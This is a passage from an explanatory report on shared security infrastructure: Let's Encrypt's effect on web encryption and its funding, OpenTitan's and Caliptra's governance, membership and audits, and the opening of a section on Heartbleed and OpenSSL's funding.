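|---|---|---|
| None (unencrypted) | 62,142 | 20,362 |
| Let's Encrypt | not yet open | 30,229 |
| Comodo (later Sectigo) | 17,624 | 32,059 |
| DigiCert | 4,669 | 20,811 |
| Symantec, GeoTrust and Thawte | 20,698 | 561 |
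| All others | 36,356 | 37,465 |

The unencrypted share of these sites fell from 44% to 14%. Let's Encrypt can't account for all of this, because the number of unencrypted sites fell by about 41,800 and only 30,229 sites were using its certificates at the end. Some of those had switched from another authority. According to Aas and colleagues, 75% of Let's Encrypt's long-popular sites had done so, which would leave only about 7,600 that were new to encryption. That percentage is uncertain, however, because they apply it to 94,000 sites, three times as many as the tracking shows.

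The largest effect should be among less popular websites, since popular ones could most easily afford a certificate before. Among encrypted sites, Let's Encrypt served 5% of the top thousand but 35% of the top million. Its certificates protected only 3.6% of the new secure connections made by people using Firefox's test version, because most page loads go to a small number of large sites, and most of those used other authorities. The rise in encrypted page loads, from 39% when Let's Encrypt began to over 95% in many places today, therefore can't be mainly the direct result of its certificates. ISRG itself says it can't claim all the credit.

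Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures of mass surveillance had also given large companies a strong reason to encrypt their traffic. Let's Encrypt probably had an indirect effect too. Browser makers can more easily warn users about unencrypted sites when every site owner can fix the problem for free, and those warnings put pressure on sites that never used Let's Encrypt.

The number of websites that Let's Encrypt serves rose 55% in 2025, from 492 million to 762 million. The worldwide share of Firefox page loads that are encrypted had already levelled off at around 80%, after rising from below 30% in roughly five years. Aas attributes the recent growth in certificates to the growth of the web itself. That explains why the encrypted share has hardly moved, but the web is unlikely to have grown by half in a single year, so some of the new sites probably switched from other certificate authorities.

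Encrypting more websites doesn't make certificates harder to forge. A browser will accept a certificate for a bank from any authority on its list, so an attacker needs to fool or break into only one of them. Aas and colleagues admit that Let's Encrypt has had only an indirect effect on this weakest-link problem. In 2011 an attacker who had broken into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, forged certificates for many major websites. In 2025 an authority issued certificates for one of Cloudflare's internet addresses without permission, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Cloudflare's *8 eMudhra certificates are compromised. Here's what you need to know* (2026) reports that another authority, eMudhra, had weak keys in eight of the certificates it used to sign others.

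Grindal and colleagues cite research in which the share of faulty certificates fell from over 12% in 2012 to 0.02% in 2017, largely because a few big certificate authorities, including Let's Encrypt, made almost no errors. But an attacker can choose the worst authority, and Let's Encrypt's good record doesn't make that authority more careful. Weak authorities are under pressure mainly from browser makers, which can require public logs and remove offenders from their lists of trusted authorities.

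### The sponsors were mostly not the sellers

Let's Encrypt avoided much of the conflict that might be expected when companies fund a free product in their own industry, because most of its funders did not sell certificates. Mozilla makes a browser, Akamai delivers web pages for other companies and Cisco sells network equipment. Free certificates made these products more attractive. Grindal and colleagues point out that browser makers profit indirectly from web traffic and so want people everywhere to feel safe online. Hosting companies also benefited, because they could offer their customers encryption without buying certificates.

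The companies that sold certificates had different interests. In 2005 Comodo, then one of the larger certificate authorities, called the meeting that led to the CA/Browser Forum. One participant told Grindal and colleagues that the stated aim was to find a way to "kill DV Certs", the cheap certificates that confirm only control of a domain. Established authorities feared that these would make certificates a high-volume, low-margin business. The attempt failed, and ten years later Let's Encrypt began giving away the same kind of certificate.

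*A PKI Rant* calls this unfair competition and a "war of attrition" by the sponsors against commercial authorities. The sellers lost potential customers, since many newly encrypted sites never had to buy a certificate, but the evidence doesn't show a collapse. Among the 141,000 tracked sites, the number using an authority other than Let's Encrypt rose from about 79,300 to 90,900. The five largest sellers charged at least as much in 2019 as in 2015. Symantec's brands lost nearly all of their sites, but probably because Google decided in 2017 to stop trusting them over improperly issued certificates.

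These numbers probably overstate slightly how well the sellers did, because they include certificates that companies such as Cloudflare obtained from an authority and passed on to their own customers, who may have paid nothing extra. Sellers also moved towards certificates that require a check of the organisation's legal identity, which is difficult to automate. Over 83% of the hundred most popular sites used these certificates in 2019.

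Certificate sellers also had little power to stop the project. Grindal and colleagues cite an estimate that the whole market for commercial certificates was worth only about $160 million in 2023, and the companies that gained from encryption were far larger. A few of them could cover a budget of $3 million, even though thousands of other beneficiaries paid nothing.

### Depending on one provider

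Let's Encrypt's success has created a new risk. It served 60.7% of all websites in January 2026, according to W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Let's Encrypt for websites* (2026). If it stopped working for long enough, certificates would expire and a large part of the web would show security warnings. It already had to cancel about two million certificates in January 2022 because of an error in its checks. It later helped write an addition to ACME that lets a certificate authority tell servers to renew early.

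Shorter certificate lifetimes leave less time to fix a failed renewal. ISRG advises servers that can't receive such instructions to renew about two-thirds of the way through a certificate's life. With a 90-day certificate, that leaves 30 days to fix a problem. Let's Encrypt will cut its standard lifetime to 45 days in 2028, which will leave 15 days, and its optional six-day certificates leave two. Shorter lifetimes limit how long a stolen key works, but they also make a long outage more damaging.

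Cloudflare gives this dependence as a reason for starting its own free authority. Linuxiac's *Cloudflare Is Building a Free Public CA to Rival Let's Encrypt* (2026) explains that few other authorities could handle a similar number of requests at short notice. Cloudflare is one of the largest users of certificates, so it may benefit enough from a second source to pay for one by itself.

Because the founders made ACME an open standard, a website that already uses it could move to Cloudflare by changing one address in its settings. But the service has no firm opening date, and the browser makers still have to approve Cloudflare's applications.

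In early December 2026, new warnings about widely used encryption methods, including one from the US National Security Agency, led Let's Encrypt to speed up its work on certificates that quantum computers can't forge. Replacing each current signature with a quantum-resistant one would add much more data to the start of every connection, slowing some connections and breaking others. Let's Encrypt's new design avoids this by using one signature to cover a whole batch of certificates.

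Let's Encrypt's *Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations* (2026) sets a target of early February 2027 but warns that the date also depends on browser makers. The programs that request certificates need new code as well. EFF still maintains the best-known one, Certbot, and is preparing it for the change on behalf of nearly 50 million domains (Portnoy and Warren, *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites*, 2026).

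## OpenTitan: a security chip whose partners pay in money and engineers

ISRG spent about $3 million in 2018, and its sponsors could cover that without demanding much control. An open chip design costs far more before anyone can use it. According to lowRISC, OpenTitan's steward, the companies behind such a project have to commit tens of millions of dollars and want some control in return. OpenTitan's partners have supplied money and also engineers, whose work is harder to count, and one of the project's more unusual rules deals with this difficulty.

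### A chip that buyers can inspect

An OpenTitan chip is a small computer with its own processor, key storage and encryption circuits. It checks the signature on a laptop's start-up code. Someone who steals the laptop could attack the chip physically, for example by firing a laser at it to make it skip the signature check, so the design also includes defences against physical attacks.

Google began shipping devices with ready-made root-of-trust chips in 2009. The vendors gave customers little or no access to the source code, according to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025), so Google could not fully judge how secure its own products were. *SYNFI* (2022), a study of how to test OpenTitan's defences before manufacture, describes the same problem with earlier root-of-trust chips in general, which product makers could use only by trusting the chip's manufacturer.

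By 2014 Google had concluded that it needed its own chip. It designed one called Titan, which was still the root of trust in its data centres in January 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025). Because the chip was private, Google could inspect all of it but had to pay the full cost, which an open design could spread across several companies. Google also hopes OpenTitan will lead the rest of the industry to adopt security features that Google favours.

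Buyers also gain some control over updates. With some security chips, a second company has to co-sign each software update. Google says an OpenTitan buyer can take ownership of the chip and then update it on its own schedule. This is useful among rivals, since few companies would want to wait for a competitor's signature before fixing a flaw.

Publishing the design also helps attackers, who can search it for weaknesses. *SYNFI* argues that the project therefore needs rigorous checks that its defences work. Buyers still can't inspect the proprietary parts, or tell from the published files whether the factory built the chip as designed.

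### From 2018 to the first laptops

Google, lowRISC and their partners started work in 2018 and announced OpenTitan in November 2019. They froze the design of the first chip, Earl Grey, in June 2023, according to OpenTitan's official timeline, and had validated chips by February 2024. Nuvoton began producing the final version in February 2025, and Chromebooks containing it went on sale in March 2026. By comparison, ISRG opened Let's Encrypt to the public only about two and a half years after its own founding.

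The pace is slow partly because nobody can repair a chip's circuits after manufacture. "You sort of get one shot with it," Dominic Rizzo, one of OpenTitan's founders, told James Morra in Electronic Design's *Open for Business* (2024). The partners also had to combine the working methods of hardware engineers, many of whom had never developed anything in public, and open-source programmers, many of whom had never designed a chip.

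Google is behind schedule in deploying the chip in its data centres. In February 2025 it expected Chromebooks with the chip to ship that year and the data-centre deployment to follow shortly afterwards. In March 2026 it was still preparing that deployment and expected it later in the year. lowRISC said on its home page that month that the chip was already in production for data centres, but Google is more likely to know the status of its own deployment.

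lowRISC's later announcements mention only Chromebooks as a home for Earl Grey. They include lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* (2026), from July, and lowRISC's *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust for area-constrained SoCs* (2026), from August. lowRISC's *Newsroom* has no headline about a data-centre deployment either. In November lowRISC said that "several Google products and services" used the chips, which might include data centres. Google may have started quietly, but there is no clear public evidence that it has.

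A second OpenTitan design, Darjeeling, fits inside a larger chip. Rivos, a chip start-up, includes it in its server processors.

### How the partners make decisions

Under OpenTitan's *Technical Charter*, lowRISC owns the project's trademarks and ultimately its online accounts. Contributors keep the copyright in their work, so no partner has to transfer ownership of its designs to lowRISC or Google.

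The charter puts a Steering Committee in charge of the project and gives each voting member one vote. The committee can make decisions only when at least 60% of the voting members are present, and normally everyone present has to agree. If they can't agree, any member may take the question to lowRISC's board of directors. A Technical Committee handles routine engineering decisions by majority vote. lowRISC's board appoints a project director, who can approve or reject proposed design changes alone.

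Because partners contribute engineers as well as money, the charter also allows a majority of the other members to remove a company from the committee if its engineers are not working towards the agreed roadmap. Otherwise, a company could earn its seat by assigning ten engineers, have them work on a feature that only its own product needs, and still appear to be contributing its share. The roadmap needs a unanimous vote, so a company can lose its seat this way only for neglecting a plan that the whole committee approved.

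OpenTitan now calls the Steering Committee its Governing Board, though the published charter still uses the old name. OpenTitan treats the charter as the definitive reference, but the two committees have newer rules of their own.

| | Technical Charter | Current committee rules |
|---|---|---|
| Vote needed on the Governing Board | Normally unanimous | 75% of those voting |
| Vote needed on the Technical Committee | Majority | 75% of those voting |
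| Members who must take part | 60% on the Governing Board | 60% on both |
| Project director | Can approve or reject design changes alone | No such role |

The Governing Board has four members, so at least three must take part in a vote. Three members can overrule the fourth if all four vote, but if only three vote, all must agree, because two out of three is less than 75%. The newer rule makes decisions harder on the Technical Committee. The committee has five sitting members, so a proposal that once needed three votes now needs four.

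It isn't clear which rule applies to the roadmap. Each partner probably still has a veto, because the charter specifically requires a unanimous vote on the roadmap and the Governing Board's rules must stay within the charter. If three partners could adopt a roadmap without the fourth, they could not use the charter's rule to remove that partner for working on something else, because the rule covers only a roadmap that everyone approved.

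Rizzo, who once held the project director's veto, had a stake in the outcome. lowRISC's *Open Silicon Coalition Rapidly Develops Integrated Secure Execution Environment* describes him as both OpenTitan's project director and the chief executive of zeroRISC, a start-up he founded after leaving Google. zeroRISC was an OpenTitan partner and was developing software for the chip. More recent descriptions of the project omit the director's role. One of them, OpenTitan's *Project Governance*, gives every top-tier member equal representation on the Governing Board.

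### What members pay for

A small group of partners contributed the money and engineering time for OpenTitan's first designs. Once the designs were finished, more companies wanted to use them, and lowRISC introduced cheaper memberships, as it explained in *Adopting best-in-class secure hardware becomes easier, faster and more affordable* (2026). OpenTitan describes the membership tiers but doesn't list prices.

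| Tier | Intended for | Main benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Companies that build a complete OpenTitan chip or want to steer the project | Seats on both committees, use of the trademark, early warning of security flaws |
| Silver | Chip makers that put OpenTitan parts in their own products | A Technical Committee seat, internal roadmaps, documents that help with design and certification |
| Bronze | Companies that use a few parts or write compatible software | A place in working groups, full test reports |
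| Tools | Makers of chip-design software | Testing of their products within the project, expert support |
| Academic and public | Universities, charities and public bodies | A place in working groups, usually without a fee |

Anyone can still use the design for free, so lowRISC sells the benefits in the table, which are what Olson called selective incentives. A chip maker that doesn't join has to work out on its own how to fit the design into its product and get it certified. It may also hear about a security flaw later than a gold member does, when customers already have its chips. Both committees keep their minutes confidential, so an outsider can't learn everything by following the public discussions.

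These incentives conflict with the project's aim of transparency, because some of the evidence that the design is sound is available only to members. Bronze members get full test reports, and silver members get checks of how the design handles deliberate faults. If lowRISC published all of this evidence, companies could trust the design more easily but would have less reason to pay.

Membership fees go first to legal compliance, handling security flaws, and the project's computers and tools. After that they pay for community support, quality improvements and publicity. Any money left over would go towards the roadmap, but so far there has been none. New features must therefore come mostly from members' own engineers or from separately funded work. A project with the same fees but no engineers from its members could maintain its existing design but would struggle to develop the next one.

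lowRISC is also careful about whose work it accepts. A volunteer might contribute a circuit that infringes somebody's patent, and the chip makers could be sued after millions of copies had left the factory. Contributors must therefore usually work for a member that takes legal responsibility for their contributions. Individuals who don't work for a company can occasionally take part after signing an agreement of their own.

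lowRISC calls its whole approach Silicon Commons. It borrows public code review and automatic testing from open-source software, and adds formal membership and the extensive checks that chip companies carry out before manufacture. lowRISC, which earns money by hosting such projects, doubts that a loose group of volunteers could run one, because design tools, test servers and manufacturing are too expensive, and because certification involves confidential work. It expects one company or a few to control most open chip projects.

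### Why outsiders might trust the design

Every proposed change to OpenTitan must pass automatic tests and a review by another engineer. The project also runs more than 40,000 tests overnight, several times a week according to OpenTitan, to catch changes that break something elsewhere. Google reports that tests exercise more than 90% of the code (code coverage) and more than 90% of the planned behaviours (functional coverage), both for the complete Earl Grey design and for its individual blocks.

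High test coverage is evidence of careful work, but it can't show that a chip is secure, because engineers can test every part of a design and still miss an attack they didn't think of. Outsiders can at least study the mistakes the project has made. *The Quest to Build Trust Earlier in Digital Design* (2024) examined part of OpenTitan's development history and found that 53% of the bugs identified had potential security implications. This does not suggest that OpenTitan is worse than other chips, because commercial designers rarely let researchers see their bugs.

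Reading the code also can't reveal everything an attacker could do to a physical chip. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security research institute, tested the chip against physical attacks. Its researchers exposed the silicon with chemicals and precision milling, fired lasers at it to cause errors, and looked for traces of secret keys in the physical signals the chip gives off as it works. They assumed a very capable attacker with the device in hand, and tested both early samples and the production chip.

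The tests led to several hardening measures, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*. Neither account explains how serious the individual weaknesses were. Fraunhofer AISEC worked with the design teams at Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton and has since joined OpenTitan as a testing partner, so it is not fully independent. Its laboratory has the highest rating under Common Criteria, an international standard for security testing, but that rating doesn't apply to the chip.

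OpenTitan's attack tests are also open source, and Fraunhofer AISEC helped improve them. Another laboratory could repeat the experiments and publish a different conclusion, which would be much harder with a proprietary chip. The laboratory would still need suitable equipment and some of the chips, which are not on general sale.

### How much depends on Google

Western Digital backed OpenTitan at its launch in 2019 because it wanted better security for storage devices, according to CDRinfo's *Western Digital, lowRISC and Google to Support OpenTitan*. By February 2024 lowRISC counted nine coalition members. In mid-2026 only Google, Nuvoton and the German security company Giesecke+Devrient still had seats on the Governing Board alongside lowRISC. Western Digital, Seagate, Winbond, Rivos, zeroRISC and the university ETH Zurich had no seats.

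None of the six seems to have explained its absence in public. Rivos has the most obvious reason, since Meta agreed to buy it in October 2025, according to Latham & Watkins (2025), the law firm that advised Meta. An OpenTitan committee list from January 2026 still included a Rivos engineer, but a later list did not. The others may have finished the work they joined to do, or no longer wanted to pay for a vote. All six may still have ties to the project, because lowRISC's home page still listed them as partners or contributors in March 2026.

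Google formally has no more power than the other members of the Governing Board. According to OpenTitan, it has one of the five filled seats on the Technical Committee, while Nuvoton and lowRISC have two each. Giesecke+Devrient has not filled its seat. But Nuvoton sells its OpenTitan chips to Google and might hesitate to vote against its customer.

lowRISC's independence is also open to question. Two Google employees joined lowRISC (2019)'s board of directors six months before OpenTitan's launch. In 2022 Google still had two of the seven seats, according to lowRISC. By April 2026 the board had shrunk to five, and lowRISC's *Team* listed two Google employees, two of lowRISC's founders and its chief executive. lowRISC (2026) appointed a new chair in May, which would reduce Google's share to a third if nobody else joined or left.

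These seats matter because lowRISC's board settles disputes that OpenTitan's Governing Board can't resolve, and nobody can amend the charter without its approval. Google doesn't have a majority, but it has more influence there than any other company. By contrast, Google had no seat on ISRG's board in 2025, and no company had more than one.

How much of the work Google does is harder to establish. OpenTitan reports more than 300 contributors, but neither it nor Google gives a breakdown by employer. The public record of changes would allow a rough estimate, because contributors have to sign off their work with a name and email address. The estimate would have to account for engineers who changed jobs during the project. Rizzo's work, for instance, would count towards Google in some years and zeroRISC in others.

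If Google left, the other partners could keep using the design, but they would lose the chip's main known customer and an unknown number of engineers. Google has good reason to stay. In OpenTitan's *The coalition*, its product manager Cyrus Stoller calls the project "the basis of Google's hardware security posture". A more likely problem is that the roadmap will follow Google's needs when they differ from those of smaller members. Those members could block such a roadmap under the unanimity rule, but they would still need engineers to build an alternative.

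New members such as Realtek and the firmware company AMI could make the project less dependent on Google. Sesame, a start-up developing smart glasses, is backing Peppermint, a smaller OpenTitan design for devices with little space or power. The project plans to finish Peppermint's software and testing in the first half of 2027.

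## Caliptra: a common security block for competing data-centre chips

Caliptra is built into each chip it protects, unlike OpenTitan's first chip, which sits beside the processor. When AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra in October 2022, the roots of trust in different suppliers' chips offered different protections. The industry had compensated with extra security chips on the motherboard, according to the Open Compute Project's *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip*. But an attacker with physical access can attach a device to the wires between two chips and change the signals, which is much harder to do to a connection inside a chip.

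Cloud companies also had a commercial reason to want something better. They sell "confidential computing", in which the hardware hides a customer's data, even from the cloud company, while programs are using it. Customers want proof that this protection is switched on, and Russinovich's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* presents Caliptra as a way to provide it.

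The founders began with different plans. SemiAnalysis understood that Microsoft and Google had wanted different roots of trust in their own chips and their suppliers' chips, and that AMD received both requests and tried to reconcile them. If so, AMD had a simple reason to share, because one block that suits two large customers costs less than two separate blocks.

### What happens when a chip starts up

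Caliptra is a computer built into a data-centre chip, and it measures about a quarter of a square millimetre, according to CHIPS Alliance. It establishes the chip's identity, records what code the chip runs (measurement) and reports this to others (attestation).

Suppose a cloud company buys a network card with Caliptra in its main chip. At the factory, the card's maker stores a random secret in the chip's fuses, which nobody can reset, in a form that only Caliptra's circuits can decode. Each time the card powers on, these circuits decode the secret, derive a signing key from it and erase the decoded copy. The maker has already signed a certificate for that key, so the cloud company can check that the card is genuine. In version 1, the card then starts up as follows:

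1. Two permanent programs begin running, one belonging to the card's maker and the other to Caliptra.
2. The maker's program passes Caliptra its firmware, the updatable software that runs on the block. Caliptra checks the firmware's signatures, records its fingerprint and runs it.
3. The maker's program takes a fingerprint of the next piece of the card's own firmware, deposits it with Caliptra and then runs that piece.
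4. Each piece of firmware does the same for the next one.
5. When the cloud company asks what the card is running, Caliptra signs the fingerprints and returns them.

Caliptra also mixes the fingerprint of its own firmware into the keys it derives for later signatures. If someone alters that firmware, the block derives different keys, so it can't sign a report as though nothing had changed.

If the cloud company worries that somebody copied the factory secret before the card arrived, it can write its own random values into spare fuses. This gives the card a new identity that the thief can't reproduce. This works only if the company registers the new identity over a connection the thief can't tamper with.

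### What each chip maker still does alone

The project shares the block's digital circuits, read-only code and firmware. Each chip maker supplies the memory, the fuses and the source of random noise, and fits the block into its own design. It also writes the firmware for the rest of the chip and arranges any certification. AMD and Nvidia can therefore use the same block without showing each other how their processors work.

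Two chips with the same Caliptra code may still differ in how well they resist attack. CHIPS Alliance strongly recommends defences against someone who disturbs the chip's power supply or reads its electrical signals, but leaves the physical design to the maker. The maker is also responsible for factory security, so customers can inspect the shared code but still have to trust the factory. With version 1.0 alone, for example, an attacker in the supply chain could substitute their own key when the maker was issuing certificates.

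Caliptra's founders wanted the shared block to be the same in every chip. Hemaprabhu Jayanna, a director of product security at AMD, told SemiAnalysis that Caliptra was "not a landing pad for vendor 'value adds'". This fits the idea that companies most easily share components that don't affect which product customers choose.

### Two organisations and one committee

The Open Compute Project (OCP), through which data-centre operators and their suppliers share hardware designs, publishes the main versions of the Caliptra specification. CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation project for open chip designs, maintains the circuits, firmware and tests, as CHIPS Alliance (2022) announced when Caliptra joined. Buyers and suppliers can discuss what the block should do at OCP while engineers work on the code at CHIPS Alliance. Google and AMD already belonged to CHIPS Alliance, and Microsoft and Nvidia joined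 when Caliptra did.

CHIPS Alliance (2023) adopted a charter for the project in May of that year. It puts a Technical Advisory Committee in charge, with three classes of member. Some maintainers review changes to the circuits, others review changes to the firmware, and voting members decide on membership and the trademark. Each participating company should have one employee in each class, so sending more engineers doesn't give it more votes.

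Volunteers can propose changes, comment on other people's and attend meetings, but they can't vote or accept changes into the code. A volunteer can join the committee with two-thirds of the votes, and under the charter the committee may consider only the technical quality of the volunteer's work. Removing a committee member or amending the charter also takes two-thirds of the votes, and CHIPS Alliance's board can veto an amendment. According to CHIPS Alliance, a Google employee chairs that board and AMD has a seat.

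The project's 2025 slides set a three-quarters threshold for major technical issues. This doesn't conflict with the charter, which sets no threshold for technical decisions. The charter lets other companies nominate employees to the committee once they have joined CHIPS Alliance and signed its agreements, but two years later the slides still listed only the four founding companies.

With four companies voting, a two-thirds threshold and a three-quarters threshold both require three votes. The charter requires two-thirds of the voting members to take part, which means at least three. If only three do, two of them could probably remove a member or amend the charter, whereas a three-quarters threshold would require all three.

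The three-quarters rule also protects each side of the market, because any three of the four founders include at least one cloud company and one chip supplier. AMD and Nvidia can't force a major technical change on Google and Microsoft, or vice versa, but either pair can block one. The two sides overlap somewhat, since Google and Microsoft also design chips.

CHIPS Alliance tells contributors that anyone proposing a large change must provide a test plan and name a person or team to maintain the feature. Without this rule, a company could add a feature for its own product and leave the other companies to maintain it.

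### Whether large buyers require it

Neither Microsoft nor Google appears to have published the purchasing requirement that SemiAnalysis predicted in 2022. CHIPS Alliance describes the block as a commitment for the founders' own products, which are the cloud chips that Google and Microsoft design and AMD's server chips. The specification's stated aim is to define functions that every chip in a cloud platform must have, but suppliers only have to follow it if a customer's contract requires it.

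Cloud companies set some security requirements together. *Open Compute Project*, by the device-auditing company Tetrel, describes an OCP document, S.O.L.I.D., that sets out the minimum these companies expect from data-centre equipment. This shows that large buyers are willing to coordinate their demands, but not that they insist on Caliptra.

Suppliers seem to expect some demand for Caliptra. Its website lists AMI, ASPEED, Axiado, Marvell, Nuvoton and ScaleFlux among the companies that have joined the community. Nuvoton also makes OpenTitan chips for Google. The companies' interest could come from private purchasing terms or from the appeal of a free design that they would otherwise have to develop themselves.

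### What a product must do to use the name

Caliptra's licence allows anyone to modify the code, but the founders don't want modified versions in products. Bryan Kelly, a Microsoft security architect, told SemiAnalysis that good security technologies often go wrong when managers put other useful features inside the protected area. Each addition gives attackers more to attack. Only audited products may use the Caliptra trademark, so the project can discourage such changes without changing the licence.

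The trademark audit is separate from OCP's broader security review, called S.A.F.E., although Keysight reports that many companies do the two together. Tetrel describes three levels of S.A.F.E. review. The first covers attacks from outside the chip, the second adds attacks between parts of the device, and the third covers physical attacks such as disturbing the hardware to cause errors. A S.A.F.E. review has no pass mark. The maker receives a full private report, fixes what it chooses, and can then publish a short signed report.

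A buyer therefore learns little from hearing that a product has "had a S.A.F.E. review" unless it also knows which level the reviewers used and which problems remain. The trademark is a stronger signal because a product can fail to earn it. Most public descriptions of how demanding the audit is come from companies that sell it, such as Tetrel and Keysight.

### What one audit found

Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to review Caliptra's firmware in August and September 2023, before the release of version 1.0. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the review. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) lists 26 findings: none critical, two high risk, five medium, six low and 13 informational.

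One of the high-risk flaws was in the permanent program. Caliptra shared a circuit for calculating fingerprints with the rest of the chip, and its check that nothing else was using the circuit was faulty. A malicious program elsewhere on the chip could have made Caliptra check genuine firmware and then run malicious firmware. The other high-risk flaw was in the attestation code. A change affecting one program could alter the key that Caliptra used to sign for another, so that the signature no longer matched the certificate.

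NCC Group tested the repairs in October. The report's summary describes every finding as fixed, but its detailed list marks one informational finding as a risk the project had accepted. The reviewers praised the choice of Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors, and found only one low-impact error of that kind. They also found hundreds of places where the code switched off some of Rust's protections, too many to check in the time available.

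Kisliakov and colleagues also raised a more basic problem with version 1. The chip maker's program handed Caliptra its firmware, and Caliptra had no reliable way to check that program, so the program was the real root of trust. They recommended letting Caliptra load its own firmware. They also wanted circuits that detect attempts to disturb the chip, because software defences only make such attacks less likely to succeed.

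The audit covered shared firmware and, briefly, some of the circuits, but didn't test a finished product. The reviewers also had to check Caliptra against an older version of an industry standard for attestation, because the latest draft was available only to members of the group writing it.

### New versions and storage keys

| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | March 2024 (specification) | Identity, measurement and attestation |
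| 2.0 | July 2025 (specification) | Control over the whole chip's start-up, and signatures that quantum computers can't forge |
| 2.1 | October 2025 (circuit design) | Quantum-resistant key exchange and management of storage keys |
| 2.2 | In development in August 2026 | Start-up over USB and more extensive testing |

Version 2.0 addresses part of NCC Group's criticism. A chip maker can now let Caliptra approve each piece of the chip's firmware before it runs, and Caliptra receives its own firmware through a dedicated interface. The maker's firmware runs on a separate small processor, so companies can add their own features without changing the shared code.

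These additions take up space on the chip. Kelly's *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (2025) gives a total of about 1.64 million logic gates, the basic switching circuits of a chip. Quantum-resistant cryptography uses about 520,000 of them, almost a third. The founders deliberately started with a small block, and each new function makes it harder to review.

Version 2.1 includes L.O.C.K., a system for managing the keys of self-encrypting drives. These drives encrypt everything they store, so destroying a drive's key makes its data unreadable. A cloud company that retires thousands of drives would like evidence that each one destroyed its key. L.O.C.K. isolates the keys in hardware and lets the drive provide a signed statement that it has erased them. Microsoft and Google developed it with Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). The last three compete to sell drives, while Microsoft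 and Google buy them for their data centres.

Each drive maker still has work of its own. CHIPS Alliance (2026) lists a talk by Samsung engineers on what L.O.C.K. needs to meet FIPS, the US government's standards for cryptographic equipment. L.O.C.K.'s requirements differ from those for the rest of Caliptra, so certifying the Caliptra block wouldn't automatically certify the drive's key system.

Engineers are adapting parts of OpenTitan for Caliptra. These parts have the same licence as Caliptra, so neither project has to negotiate terms to use the other's code. lowRISC, OpenTitan's steward, is helping Google and Microsoft test Caliptra 2.2, including its circuits for encryption and random numbers. They plan to publish a testing framework that other security projects can use. A repair or a better test in one project can then help the other, though a flaw in a shared circuit could affect both.

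### Which products contain it

The clearest examples are chips that manage servers remotely, for instance by restarting them or updating their firmware. ServeTheHome lists Caliptra among the features of ASPEED's AST2700. Lattice (2026) describes the AST1840, which combines technology from ASPEED and Lattice with a root of trust based on Caliptra 2. Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its control chips.

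It is harder to tell whether the founders' own chips with Caliptra inside have reached data centres. SemiAnalysis expected Google's and Microsoft's chips to include it in 2024 and AMD's soon afterwards, but public confirmation is lacking. In October, *Caliptra 2.1* (Kelly, 2025) reported "broad adoption" without naming a product. In his talk that year, Kelly described Microsoft putting its own key-storage security chip, which is not Caliptra, in every new Azure server.

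### Open code under the founders' control

Caliptra's code is open, but its four founders decide who joins its committee, which major changes go ahead and what a product must do to use the name. AMD and Nvidia, as founders, may therefore help to set the audit conditions for a competitor's product. Microsoft's Bharat Pillilli leads the working group, according to CHIPS Alliance.

Companies without a vote can still follow the public technical discussions, contribute for free, and copy the code to develop it separately. But threatening to develop a separate version gives them little leverage if customers insist on the official name. The trademark's owners therefore gain more power over these companies as the trademark becomes more successful.

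Google and Microsoft, the cloud companies on the committee, benefit from having more suppliers, so they have little reason to let AMD or Nvidia use the audit to keep a competitor out. This gives a new processor supplier some protection, but it gives less to a rival cloud company, which might want a feature that neither Google nor Microsoft needs. Admitting one or two companies from outside the founding group to the committee would be a more convincing safeguard than relying on the founders' interests.

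### One flaw in every supplier's chip

If every supplier uses the same block, an attacker who finds a flaw in it may be able to attack all their chips. Kelly argues that a common design lets companies concentrate their effort on strengthening it. With ten separate designs, they would have to spread the same experts across all of them. The founders' engineers test each Caliptra release, outside firms check it mathematically, and the project publishes its tests and results.

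Suppose ten suppliers each design their own root of trust, and each design has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one supplier has one is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Now suppose all ten use a common design, and the extra attention reduces its chance of a serious flaw to 5%. The chance that any supplier is affected falls from 65% to 5%, but a flaw would affect all ten at once. With separate designs, the chance that all ten are affected is one in ten billion.

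The better choice depends on what the cloud company fears most. If an attacker can enter its network through any one device (the weakest-link case), the common design is much safer. If the company mainly needs some servers to keep working while it repairs the others, it has a reason to prefer separate designs. Real suppliers often make similar mistakes, so separate designs offer less protection than this calculation suggests.

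Caliptra's engineers can repair many flaws in chips already in use with newer firmware, which the project's compatibility list allows on version 1.0 hardware. They can't repair the circuits or the permanent program this way. NCC Group found the firmware-swapping flaw in that program about six months before the version 1.0 specification came out. If it had found the flaw after chip makers began production, every chip already made would have kept it.

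## OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega: paying to maintain software that nobody owns

The companies behind OpenTitan and Caliptra agreed on how to pay for building them. These companies also depend on older open-source programs, many of which volunteers wrote without any such agreement. In April 2014, a flaw called Heartbleed drew attention to how little funding some of these programs had.

Heartbleed was a mistake in OpenSSL, a free code library that many web servers used to encrypt connections. A computer connected to such a server could check that the link was still open by sending a short message for the server to repeat. The request included the message and its length, but OpenSSL didn't check that the length was right. An attacker could send a single letter, claim the message was about 64,000 letters long, and get back the letter followed by whatever was next to it in the server's memory. Each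 request could reveal up to 64 kilobytes, according to ADTmag's *Learning from Heartbleed* (2014), and the attacker could keep sending requests until one revealed a password or the server's secret key.

The faulty code had been public for two years. The programmer responsible had helped write the standard for the feature, the OpenSSL team had reviewed the code, and large companies and government agencies had used it without reporting a problem. Steve Marquess, president of the OpenSSL Software Foundation, which raised money for the project, wrote in a blog post that month that the mystery was why such failures didn't happen more often.

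### One full-time developer

The foundation typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for programmers, estimated that this would buy 20 hours of a good programmer's time to maintain more than half a million lines of code.

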